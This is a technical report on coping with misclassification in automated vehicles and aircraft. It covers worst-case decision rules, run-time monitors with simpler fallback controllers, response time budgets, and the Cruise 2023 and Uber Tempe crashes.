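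A system with several uncertain inputs can divide the acceptable uncertainty among them, which makes each limit stricter. It can instead combine the uncertainties first and apply one limit to the final distance, which avoids some unnecessary caution but requires a more complicated calculation. Groß and colleagues leave open how errors in successive estimates depend on each other. At ten estimates a second, a limit of one in a million allows an average of one excessively low value per 28 hours or so of driving, but these values could occur in long runs.

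### From numbers to classes

The same formula can use the class of the vehicle ahead instead of friction. *Uncertainty-aware RSS* (Carella, Oleinichenko and Schleiß, 2023) proposes using a classifier to recognise the type of vehicle, since different types brake at different rates, and accounting for the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose a lorry can brake at up to 6 m/s² and a car at up to 9 m/s². At 70 km/h, the follower needs 10.5 metres more behind the car than behind the lorry, because the car can stop in a shorter distance. If the label "lorry" is doubtful, the follower should keep the distance it would need behind a car.

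Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* describes a system that replaces a doubtful class with a broader one. If the system cannot tell whether an object in its lane is a parked obstacle or a moving vehicle, it reports "lane obstruction". An action then counts as safe only if it is safe for everything the broader class covers, so the car prepares to stop instead of assuming that the object will drive on. Czarnecki allows an error chance of at most one in a billion for whether something obstructs the lane, but one in 10,000 for whether the obstruction is a vehicle. In his 2019 slides, he concluded that machine learning could not yet provide the certainty that collision avoidance requires.

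A mathematical argument also supports acting on the worst plausible class. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) considered a system that has only a set of classes and the probability that the set contains the true one. They proved that choosing the action whose worst outcome across this set is least bad is optimal for a decision-maker who wants a result guaranteed with that probability. This decision-maker ignores how bad the outcome is in the remaining cases.

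Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add those cases back. If α is the maximum probability that the true class lies outside the set, the worst possible average loss of an action is

L = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. Suppose the set contains only "static object" and α is 1 percent. Keeping speed has a loss of 0 if the object is a post and 1,000 if it is a person, so L is 10. Slowing down has losses of 2 and 5, so L is 2.03. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues would keep the speed, while this one slows down unless α is below about 0.2 percent.

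Wang and Dobriban tested the two rules on driving photographs in which the areas ahead, to the left and to the right could each be free or occupied. When α rose above about 3 percent, the first rule's average loss began to increase, while their own rule's stayed stable. They describe the experiment as a toy version of driving.

A simpler response is to reduce speed as uncertainty grows. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a real driverless racing car. Its classifier sorts the track ahead into seven layouts, from straight to sharp left or right, and was correct on 75.5 percent of test images. The car slows as entropy rises. Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities, and for seven classes it runs from 0 to about 2.8. The car runs at the full requested speed below 2.2, drops to 90, 80 and then 60 percent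 of that speed as entropy increases, and cuts the throttle at 2.6.

On a regular track, the car slowed mainly at complex turns and sometimes almost stopped. With fallen or randomly placed cones, it slowed for much of the run. Manchingal and colleagues recorded the speeds but did not report whether slowing down prevented any mistakes, and their thresholds allow serious ones. An even split among four layouts has an entropy of only 2, so the car would continue at full speed even if one of the four was a sharp bend. When the classifier mistook a sharp right turn for a gentle left one, the entropy averaged 2.31, enough to reduce the speed only to 80 percent. Entropy measures how much doubt there is but not which layouts are in doubt, whereas a worst-case rule would set the speed for the sharpest plausible bend.

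### Choosing the riskiest plausible state

The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the worst-case idea to several measurements at once. The test system keeps a simulated car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Neural networks use camera images to estimate the car's heading, its position in the lane and the gap in front of it. The method adds two steps before the controller acts:

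1. Another network converts the estimate into a set of states the car might really be in. It learned from about 5,000 examples of estimates paired with true states.
2. A formula scores each possible state by how close it is to a collision or to leaving the lane, and the controller receives the riskiest one in place of the original estimate.

For example, if the estimated gap is 20 metres but the set runs from 14 to 23, the controller acts as if the gap were 14.

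The paper proves that the car stays safe if the controller is safe when it receives the true state, the set always contains the true state, and any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. The chosen state is at least as risky as the true one, so an action that is safe for the chosen state is also safe for the true state.

The last condition is reasonable for the gap, since braking hard enough for a gap of 14 metres is also enough for one of 20. It is harder to meet for steering. In one of the paper's examples, risk is the distance from the centre of the lane, so a car at the left edge is as risky as one at the right edge. But steering right moves the first car back towards the centre and sends the second out of its lane. In the experiments, the researchers adjusted the weights in the risk formula by trial and error to satisfy the condition, but did not prove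 that they had succeeded.

The experiments covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the neural networks alone, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, all of them in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and left 12 unsafe. In the scenarios it made safe, the car took on average only 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

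In all 12 failures, the true state was outside the set, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply. If the true gap is 8 metres and the set runs from 14 to 23, the controller brakes for a gap of 14 metres and cannot detect that it is braking too little. On separate test data, the set missed the true state 8.8 percent of the time, whereas the friction simulation allowed at most one miss in 100,000. A larger set would miss less often, but it would make the car drive more cautiously all the time.

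### When no value is cautious in every direction

Braking for a possible pedestrian protects someone in front of the car but may endanger the people behind it. The friction example has a similar conflict. The cautious assumption is high friction for the leader's brakes and low friction for the follower's, but both vehicles drive on much the same road, so no single value is cautious for both. The follower could assume a friction of 1.1 for the leader and 0.1 for itself, but this is impractical because at 70 km/h it would have to stay about 175 metres behind, plus the distance it travels while reacting. Groß and colleagues avoid this by treating only the leader's friction as uncertain.

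In such cases, the system has to compare actions instead of looking for one cautious value. The worst case for keeping speed is that the object is a person, and the worst case for braking hard is that a lorry close behind cannot stop. Suppose these have losses of 1,000 and 200, and slowing gently while moving away from the kerb has a worst-case loss of 50. The car should slow gently because that action has the smallest worst-case loss, although considering only the person or only the lorry would not lead to exactly that choice. Czarnecki cites a related rule for automated vehicles, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

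Starting early makes the conflict much smaller. A car slowing from 50 to 20 km/h can brake gently, at 1 m/s², if it begins 100 metres before the object. This takes about 81 metres and gives the lorry plenty of time to respond. A car that waits until the last 20 metres has to brake at 4 m/s². This supports the National Academies' approach of slowing down while the object is still far away, even though the classifier is least reliable at that distance and many objects will turn out to be posts.

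A planner can also delay hard braking as long as the car will still have enough room to avoid the object later. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that weighs the probability that an object exists against the car's remaining room for evasive action, which allows it to tolerate phantom objects (detections of things that are not there). The delay gives the sensors more time to detect whether the object is real, but if it is, the car has to brake harder, which increases the risk to traffic behind it.

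Caution also has drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. Czarnecki notes that rules of this kind make automated cars drive more conservatively than people, for example when merging, where drivers negotiate for space. A car that assumes the worst about every approaching vehicle may wait a long time at the end of a slip road, where standing still is also dangerous. If every available action is too dangerous under some plausible assumption, the car needs to slow down before it reaches such places, or have another controller that can take over.

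## Fallback channels and safe states

A cautious planner still depends on its classifier for some warning that caution is needed, and in some situations it has no safe action left. Designers of critical systems therefore often add a second, simpler controller that can take over from the learned one. The learned controller operates most of the time because it performs better. When a monitor detects a problem with it, a switch transfers control to the simpler one.

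Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened. Engineers call this and related designs run-time assurance.

The main advantage of pairing a complex function with a monitor and a fallback is that the complex function doesn't have to meet the strictest standard. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical split for conventional software, in which the monitor and the fallback meet level A and the complex function only level C.

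### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A switch that hands control to the fallback only once the system is in danger may act too late. Engineers therefore define a recoverable set, R, of all states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. For each command from the learned controller, the switch predicts the resulting state, x′, and allows the command only if x′ is in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. A system that starts in R stays there as long as the predictions are right and the fallback works as verified.

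Suppose a car's fallback simply brakes at 4 m/s². At speed v, it can stop before a stationary obstacle at distance d if

d ≥ v² / (2 × 4).

At 50 km/h, this distance is about 24 metres. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over at least 25.5 metres from the obstacle. If it took over at 15 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the fallback needs 39 metres to stop the car. The recoverable set shrinks in rain, when a camera classifier is also more likely to make mistakes.

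The calculation assumes that the switch has correct information about where the obstacles are and how they may move. A car passing a post at 50 km/h with a metre to spare is in a recoverable state. If the obstacle is a person, the state is unrecoverable, because no fallback can stop the car in time if the person steps off the kerb. A switch that takes its labels from the classifier will treat the person in the dark coat as a post and leave the learned controller in charge. Run-time assurance protects against bad commands, but it protects against bad labels only if the monitor has another source of information. Fenn and colleagues therefore require the monitor to receive trusted inputs.

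In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for run-time assurance in aviation compelling, but doubt that a learned component can meet the conditions for the split between levels A and C. Under current practice, the component has to reach at least level C, the monitor has to detect all its failures in all operating conditions, and none of these failures may disable the monitor. Designers can meet the last condition by isolating the monitor. There has been some progress towards level C. They cite work that demonstrates compatibility with it for selected applications, including a classifier of runway signs. Detecting every failure remains the hardest condition, since the three monitors in the runway experiment together caught less than half of the network's errors.

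Giving the monitor its own sensor makes it more independent. Fenn and colleagues cite a rival proposal, model-centred assurance, whose developers argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, because the main system's perception will surely be better equipped. This is a good argument if the monitor has to recognise everything the main system does. A monitor that only has to detect whether something solid is in the way has a much easier task, and a modest sensor may be enough, but such a monitor would also slow the car down for bins and signposts.

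Designers also need to consider how often the fallback will be in control. In the runway experiment, the three monitors together rejected 41 percent of images. A simple fallback system would have to handle all of those cases, and an aircraft operator might reasonably question whether the learned system was worth buying. Fenn and colleagues allow for a fallback with only "limp home" capability, but whether that is acceptable depends on how often the main component fails.

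### Commands that are safe now and wrong later

A car can keep a safe distance from every object and still be driving somewhere it should not go, such as a closed freeway lane. Tsai and Hariri extended the switching rule to such cases. Their monitor predicts the result of a command over several steps and rejects the command if any predicted state breaks a driving-safety limit or a mission condition. The mission conditions are to pass the required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach the goal before the fuel budget runs out. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at reduced speed.

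They tested this in a driving simulator by deliberately corrupting the high-level commands in 108 runs for each method. The car completed its mission in 44 percent of runs both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With the new monitor, it completed its mission in 73 percent of runs, and the share of runs in which it entered a restricted area fell from 31 to 15 percent.

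The Simplex monitor was not designed to check missions, so its result mostly confirms that a monitor protects only the properties it checks. More than a quarter of missions still failed with the new monitor. The experiment also gave the new monitor the restricted areas as part of the mission description. If a classifier misreads a sign that closes a road, this kind of monitor will help only if the closure is also on the car's map.

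### Errors that engineers can list in advance

The switch's task is easiest when engineers know exactly which inputs the learned component gets wrong. They can find this out for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes the position, heading and speed of an approaching aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The right advisory for each encounter comes from a precomputed table that needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Neural networks can hold nearly the same information in far less space, but they get some advisories wrong, and a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the other one.

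Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the table for the encounters in which the network cannot be trusted. They studied a reduced case with fixed speeds for both aircraft and worked in four steps:

1. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances, bearings and headings.
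2. For each box, verification software tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside the box was consistent with the table.
3. Where the software could not prove this, they stored the original table entries.
4. In flight, a check module looks for the current encounter among the stored boxes. If it finds a match, the aircraft follows the table, and otherwise it follows the network.

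False alarms do little harm in this design. If the software fails to prove that a correct box is correct, the box takes up a little memory, but the aircraft still gets the right advisory.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a similar system for two simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance logic, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every encounter in the lookup table's grid, rather than using proofs, and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. The counts in the second and fourth rows of the table follow from their figures.

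| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Encounters in the grid | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored with the right answer | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored answers | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems fit in current flight computers and match the table at every grid point. A less accurate network would increase the memory they need without making them less correct.

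The guarantee has limits. A real encounter usually lies between grid points, and the system rounds it to the nearest one. If the 41 headings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the heading by up to 4.5 degrees. Damour and colleagues avoid this problem by using boxes that cover whole ranges. The simplified version for turns also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a production system would be much larger, with about 1.2 billion encounters in each part of the full ACAS Xu logic, compared with about 54,000 in theirs. Both studies also assume that the table and the measured positions are correct. If the other aircraft reports a wrong position, the table and the network will both give advice for the wrong encounter.

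Engineers cannot list the right label for every picture a pedestrian classifier might see, because the possible pictures are practically unlimited and no reference gives the right label for each. But they can list conditions in which the classifier is known to do badly, such as low light. A domain monitor with its own sensor, which Fenn and colleagues include among their designs, can then switch the car to its fallback at dusk without determining whether any particular label is wrong.

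### A second way of perceiving the road

When engineers can't list the possible errors, the system can fall back on a different method of perception. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) designed a car with two perception paths. The main path runs several learned models on different sensors, and a "function monitor" compares their results within a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed. If the results differ, a voter excludes the model that deviates from the majority. The fallback path uses no machine learning. It clusters the points measured by a lidar (a laser scanner) and applies fixed rules about size and shape, so that a rectangle counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. An "anomaly monitor" switches to this path when the camera image contains something unlike the training data.

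The two monitors were tested separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera model labelled it a truck, the lidar model did not recognise any vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, the system could detect the disagreement but could not settle it by majority vote.

In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model with the recorded scene, and on the next run the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no flag. This is the intended result, but it removes a layer of protection, because the car now relies on the planner alone to stop for the person.

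Both tests ended in an emergency stop or no intervention. Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated the switch to the lidar path, so their results support the monitors but not the fallback. The fallback can also misclassify. A person lying down does not look much like an upright cylinder. The pedestrian in the dark coat stands next to a signpost, and a program that groups nearby points may merge the two into one object. These errors matter less if the car treats every large enough cluster as an obstacle, whatever its class.

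The handover can be dangerous because the two paths may detect different objects. If the camera path has found a cyclist whom the lidar path misses, the cyclist disappears from the planner's list when the system switches. The planner should therefore keep the earlier objects until the fallback has confirmed that the space is empty. More generally, Fenn and colleagues say that switching may need its own safety requirements when the fallback only approximates the main component.

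### What a proof about the response covers

After a monitor detects a problem, the system must choose how strongly to react. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a program that makes this choice for robots working beside people. The program is written in Lean 4, a language that can both run programs and check mathematical proofs about them. Its inputs are the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. The program compares the measurements with fixed thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels, and selects an action.

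| Risk level | Causes in the case study | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or person far enough away | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or contact force too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved several properties of the program for every possible combination of measurements and thresholds. The program never selects an action that its policy forbids for the current risk level. It lets the robot continue without restriction only when the level is "safe". It always selects the mildest action the policy permits, so it does not stop the robot when slowing it down is enough. A further violation, such as too much force, can raise the risk level but never lower it.

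These results follow fairly directly from how the program is built. They are useful because they apply to the program that runs, so engineers don't have to show that the code matches a separately verified model. Testing could not cover every combination of inputs, and an error in this short piece of logic could cancel the benefit of everything before it.

The proofs assume that the measurements are right. If a camera classifier reports that nobody is present when a worker is reaching into the robot's workspace, the program can assign the level "safe" and let the robot continue without contradicting the proofs. The contact force might raise the level, but only after the robot has touched the worker. The proofs also hold for any thresholds, including a stopping distance of one millimetre. Rashid leaves sensing outside the formal model and makes whoever installs the system responsible for suitable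 thresholds. The program has run on seven example situations but not yet on a physical robot.

Selecting the mildest permitted action adds no margin for uncertainty about the risk level, so the designer has to add any such margin earlier, for example by using the shortest plausible distance to the person instead of the measured distance.

### Where a system can safely stop

The last action in a list like Rashid's is usually a stop, but a stopped system isn't always safe. A robot arm that freezes while pinning someone against a table keeps pressing. Trains come closest to having a universal safe state, because the signalling keeps other trains out of the occupied stretch of track. A driverless train whose door camera fails can stay at the platform. Even so, a train that is on fire should not stop in a tunnel.

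After a partial failure, the best places for a self-driving car to stop tend to be the hardest to reach. Stopping in its lane is quick and requires little perception, but other drivers may run into the car, and it may block an ambulance. Pulling over removes it from traffic but requires it to detect a free space and steer into it, possibly with the same perception that has just failed. Continuing slowly to a lay-by requires even more of the system.

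An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If a landing aid loses track of the runway, the crew can use another navigation aid or climb away and try again, but something has to fly the aircraft until it lands. The fallback therefore needs to keep working for the rest of the flight, which may be hours.

Degraded operation is a middle option between full service and a stop, in which the system continues with reduced abilities and tighter limits. The limits should be based on what the fallback can do. Suppose a car's fallback path detects obstacles reliably up to 15 metres away, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². The car can then stop within its detection range only at speeds up to about 33 km/h. That speed is reasonable on a side street but dangerous on a motorway, so a car using this fallback could keep driving on a side street but might have to leave a motorway early.

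The car industry calls the end point the minimal risk condition. In SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. A designer who specifies only "reach a minimal risk condition" still has to decide whether the car should stop where it is or move, and that choice can determine whether someone lives or dies.

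### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

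Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the car selected this response. After a collision, a subsystem assessed who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would then pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the subsystem wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The published accounts don't establish whether the subsystem used machine learning, but the error was a misclassification in a component meant to select a safe state.

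An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors behind the decision, according to Carrier Management (2024). The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and estimated its own position incorrectly. Koopman's reconstruction from the investigation reports suggests why the first two errors occurred. The car last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. She was then so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

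The initial stop worked better because it did not depend on a label. The car braked for "occupied space" ahead, which it treated as a possible vulnerable road user. Its response after the collision included no similar precaution. Koopman argues that the car had enough information to take one, because it had been tracking a pedestrian who was probably struck and had then lost track of her. In his view, it should at least have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. A rule such as "after a collision, do not move while a nearby pedestrian is unaccounted for" would have kept the car in place, whichever side it registered the impact on.

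Pulling over was a defensible default. Koopman notes that the city had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews and traffic, and a car that stays in its lane after every minor scrape adds to that problem. But moving with a person underneath is far worse than blocking the lane unnecessarily. Suppose blocking the lane has a loss of 1 and moving with a person underneath has a loss of 1,000. The car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. A single judgement about the side of the impact, made from sensors with a poor view of the area under the car, could hardly justify that much confidence.

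Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Before this collision, Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Road testing on that scale would probably not have revealed the fault, so the company would have had to find it by analysing what the car does after each kind of impact.

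In the recall report, Cruise said the fault could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman found that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet when the car hit her. If so, engineers who tested the update only with people lying in the road would have missed part of the problem.

A much simpler monitor stopped the car from dragging her further. Her body resisted the car's movement and one wheel began to spin. The monitor detected the mismatch between the intended and actual motion and put the car into a degraded mode. Without it, the pull-over might have continued for up to 30 metres. The monitor worked without any information about pedestrians, but it triggered a gradual stop, so the car took another three seconds to come to rest.

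## Acting in time without reacting to every false alarm

A correct response can still take too long, as the Cruise car's gradual stop did. Designers therefore set a deadline for each response, which also limits how long the system can check whether an alarm is real.

### The time budget

ISO 26262 calls this budget the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The chipmaker Texas Instruments compares it to "process safety time" in IEC 61508. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the scheme to networked devices, divides the response into a detection interval and a reaction interval. The reaction interval lasts until the system is under control again, so it includes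 both choosing an action and carrying it out. The response is fast enough if

t_detect + t_decide + t_act ≤ FTTI.

A misclassification is usually not a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term, but designers can budget time for responding to it as they would for a fault. They count from the first wrong label that could affect what the car does.

It is harder to say when the clock stops. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, carmakers can record definitively when a fault occurred, but they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Suppose a person steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Without braking, the car arrives in 2.2 seconds. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes about 2 seconds, which seems to leave almost no time for detection. But a braking car covers less ground, so the designer can instead stop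 the clock at the last moment when full braking still prevents a collision. For distance d, speed v and deceleration a, the time available before the brakes take effect is

(d − v² / 2a) / v.

The time limit here is about 1.2 seconds. Cheng et al. (2023) also warn in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* that if a monitor takes too long to detect that the system has missed an object, even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

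The components have to share this time. If the camera and its monitor take 0.8 of the 1.2 seconds, the planner and brakes have 0.4 seconds left. ISO 26262 requires designers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) points out that agreeing on a single safety concept is especially complicated in commercial trucks, where development is spread widely.

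Different parts of one machine can have very different time limits. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026) that a robot can plan its task slowly while it corrects its grip rapidly. They also warn that a target position can become outdated while the robot is computing how to reach it.

### Waiting for several frames

A car that reacts to the first suspicious frame responds fastest, but it also reacts to every false flag. If its monitor checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 5 percent of them, independently of each other, it produces 1,800 false flags an hour. If the car responds only to three flags in a row, it responds needlessly about four times an hour.

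Waiting for three flags in a row delays the response, and the delay grows if the monitor is unreliable. If the monitor flags a real error in 90 percent of frames, three flags in a row take 3.7 frames on average. If it flags the error in only half of the frames, they take 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. A rule that requires three flags in the last five frames tolerates gaps. At the 50 percent flag rate, it detects the error within five frames half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for three in a row, but it causes about 23 false alarms an hour.

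In practice, false alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, as wrong labels do, so waiting for three frames removes fewer of them than this calculation suggests.

The table shows how much distance waiting adds for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The illustrative inputs are ten frames a second, a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road.

| | Three frames | Three frames and one more second |
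|---|---|---|
| Time before the brakes take effect | 0.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 8.3 m | 22.2 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 22.1 m | 36.0 m |

If a person is standing 23 metres ahead, the first car stops just short of them and the second hits them at about 49 km/h.

A designer can allow for the extra second by lowering the car's speed. At 30 km/h, the car can wait the extra second and still stop within about 18 metres. The car can also brake gently while it waits. At the original speed, braking at 2 m/s² during the extra second shortens the total stopping distance from 36 to about 31 metres, and if the alarm is false, the car has lost only about 7 km/h.

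Filtering can also hide an error. Many systems contain a tracker, a component that keeps a record of detected objects so that a brief miss doesn't remove them from the planner's list. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and calculates that with a stopped car ahead, five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that checks only the tracker's output can't detect the problem until nine of those fourteen frames have passed, so it should check the detector's output as well.

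In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions depended much more on how long gaps in detection lasted than on how often the system detected the other car. Even with a low detection rate, the following car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

A monitor can also use frames it has already received, which adds no waiting time. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes such a monitor for a lidar-based detector. It uses the detector's internal values over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The table compares it with a single-frame version.

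| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms with one frame | False alarms with four frames |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| 95% | 81.8% | 75.9% |

False alarms are shown as a share of the frames in which the detector missed nothing. The extra frames helped, but the monitor still raises far too many false alarms to be used to trigger hard braking. Even at the 80 percent setting, it would raise nearly one a second on this dataset, which has two labelled frames a second. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-cost warning signal rather than a complete safeguard. A related version predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. This could give the car more time to respond, though some of those misses may already have begun when the monitor predicted them.

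### The Uber collision in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe first detected a woman with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her, when it still had ample room to stop. The NTSB reconstructed what the car's system did in that time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
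| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, and it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system treated her as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane and assumed she would continue along it. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

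The system then did nothing for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision required braking beyond the system's limits, which were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of change. Uber had introduced the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

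The classifier's error was that it never labelled her a pedestrian. The rest of the response followed rules that Uber's engineers had chosen:

- Discard an object's tracking history when its label changes.
- Treat an unknown object as stationary.
- Do not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intends to cross.
- Wait one second before responding to an emergency.
- After the wait, brake hard only if this can still prevent the collision.

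In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued that hazard identification would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. The third rule supports this criticism, since Uber already trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In a later reconstruction with a crash dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

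When the one-second wait began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so the wait was not the main reason it failed to stop. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking force build up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

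The system lost far more time by discarding her previous positions whenever its label for her changed. It had detected an object for 5.6 seconds, but no label lasted much longer than a second. A rule that waits for consistent frames should therefore count evidence that something is moving towards the car's path, whatever its label. If the count restarts with every new label, an object whose label keeps changing may never trigger a response.

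Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without waiting. In Uber's own simulation of the collision, newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

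### Harm from needless braking

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated Honda's automatic emergency braking after drivers complained that it activated without cause. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints about CR-V and Accord models. After removing duplicates from all its sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The investigation covered 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system.

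According to Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*, the upgrade made the investigation an engineering analysis, the last step before the regulator can seek a recall. In 2025, NHTSA opened another engineering analysis. It covered an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles, with reports of three crashes and eight injuries.

NHTSA (2026) investigated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars for sudden slowing while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. The regulator found no collisions, and new incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure was not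 a finding that no defect exists.

In the Tesla case, a function other than emergency braking slowed the car, and drivers typically overrode it by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has no driver to do this. The Honda figures come from reports whose link to the alleged defect was still under investigation. Neither case shows how many of the events began with a misclassification, but the Honda reports are a good reason to treat needless hard braking as a hazard with its own requirement.

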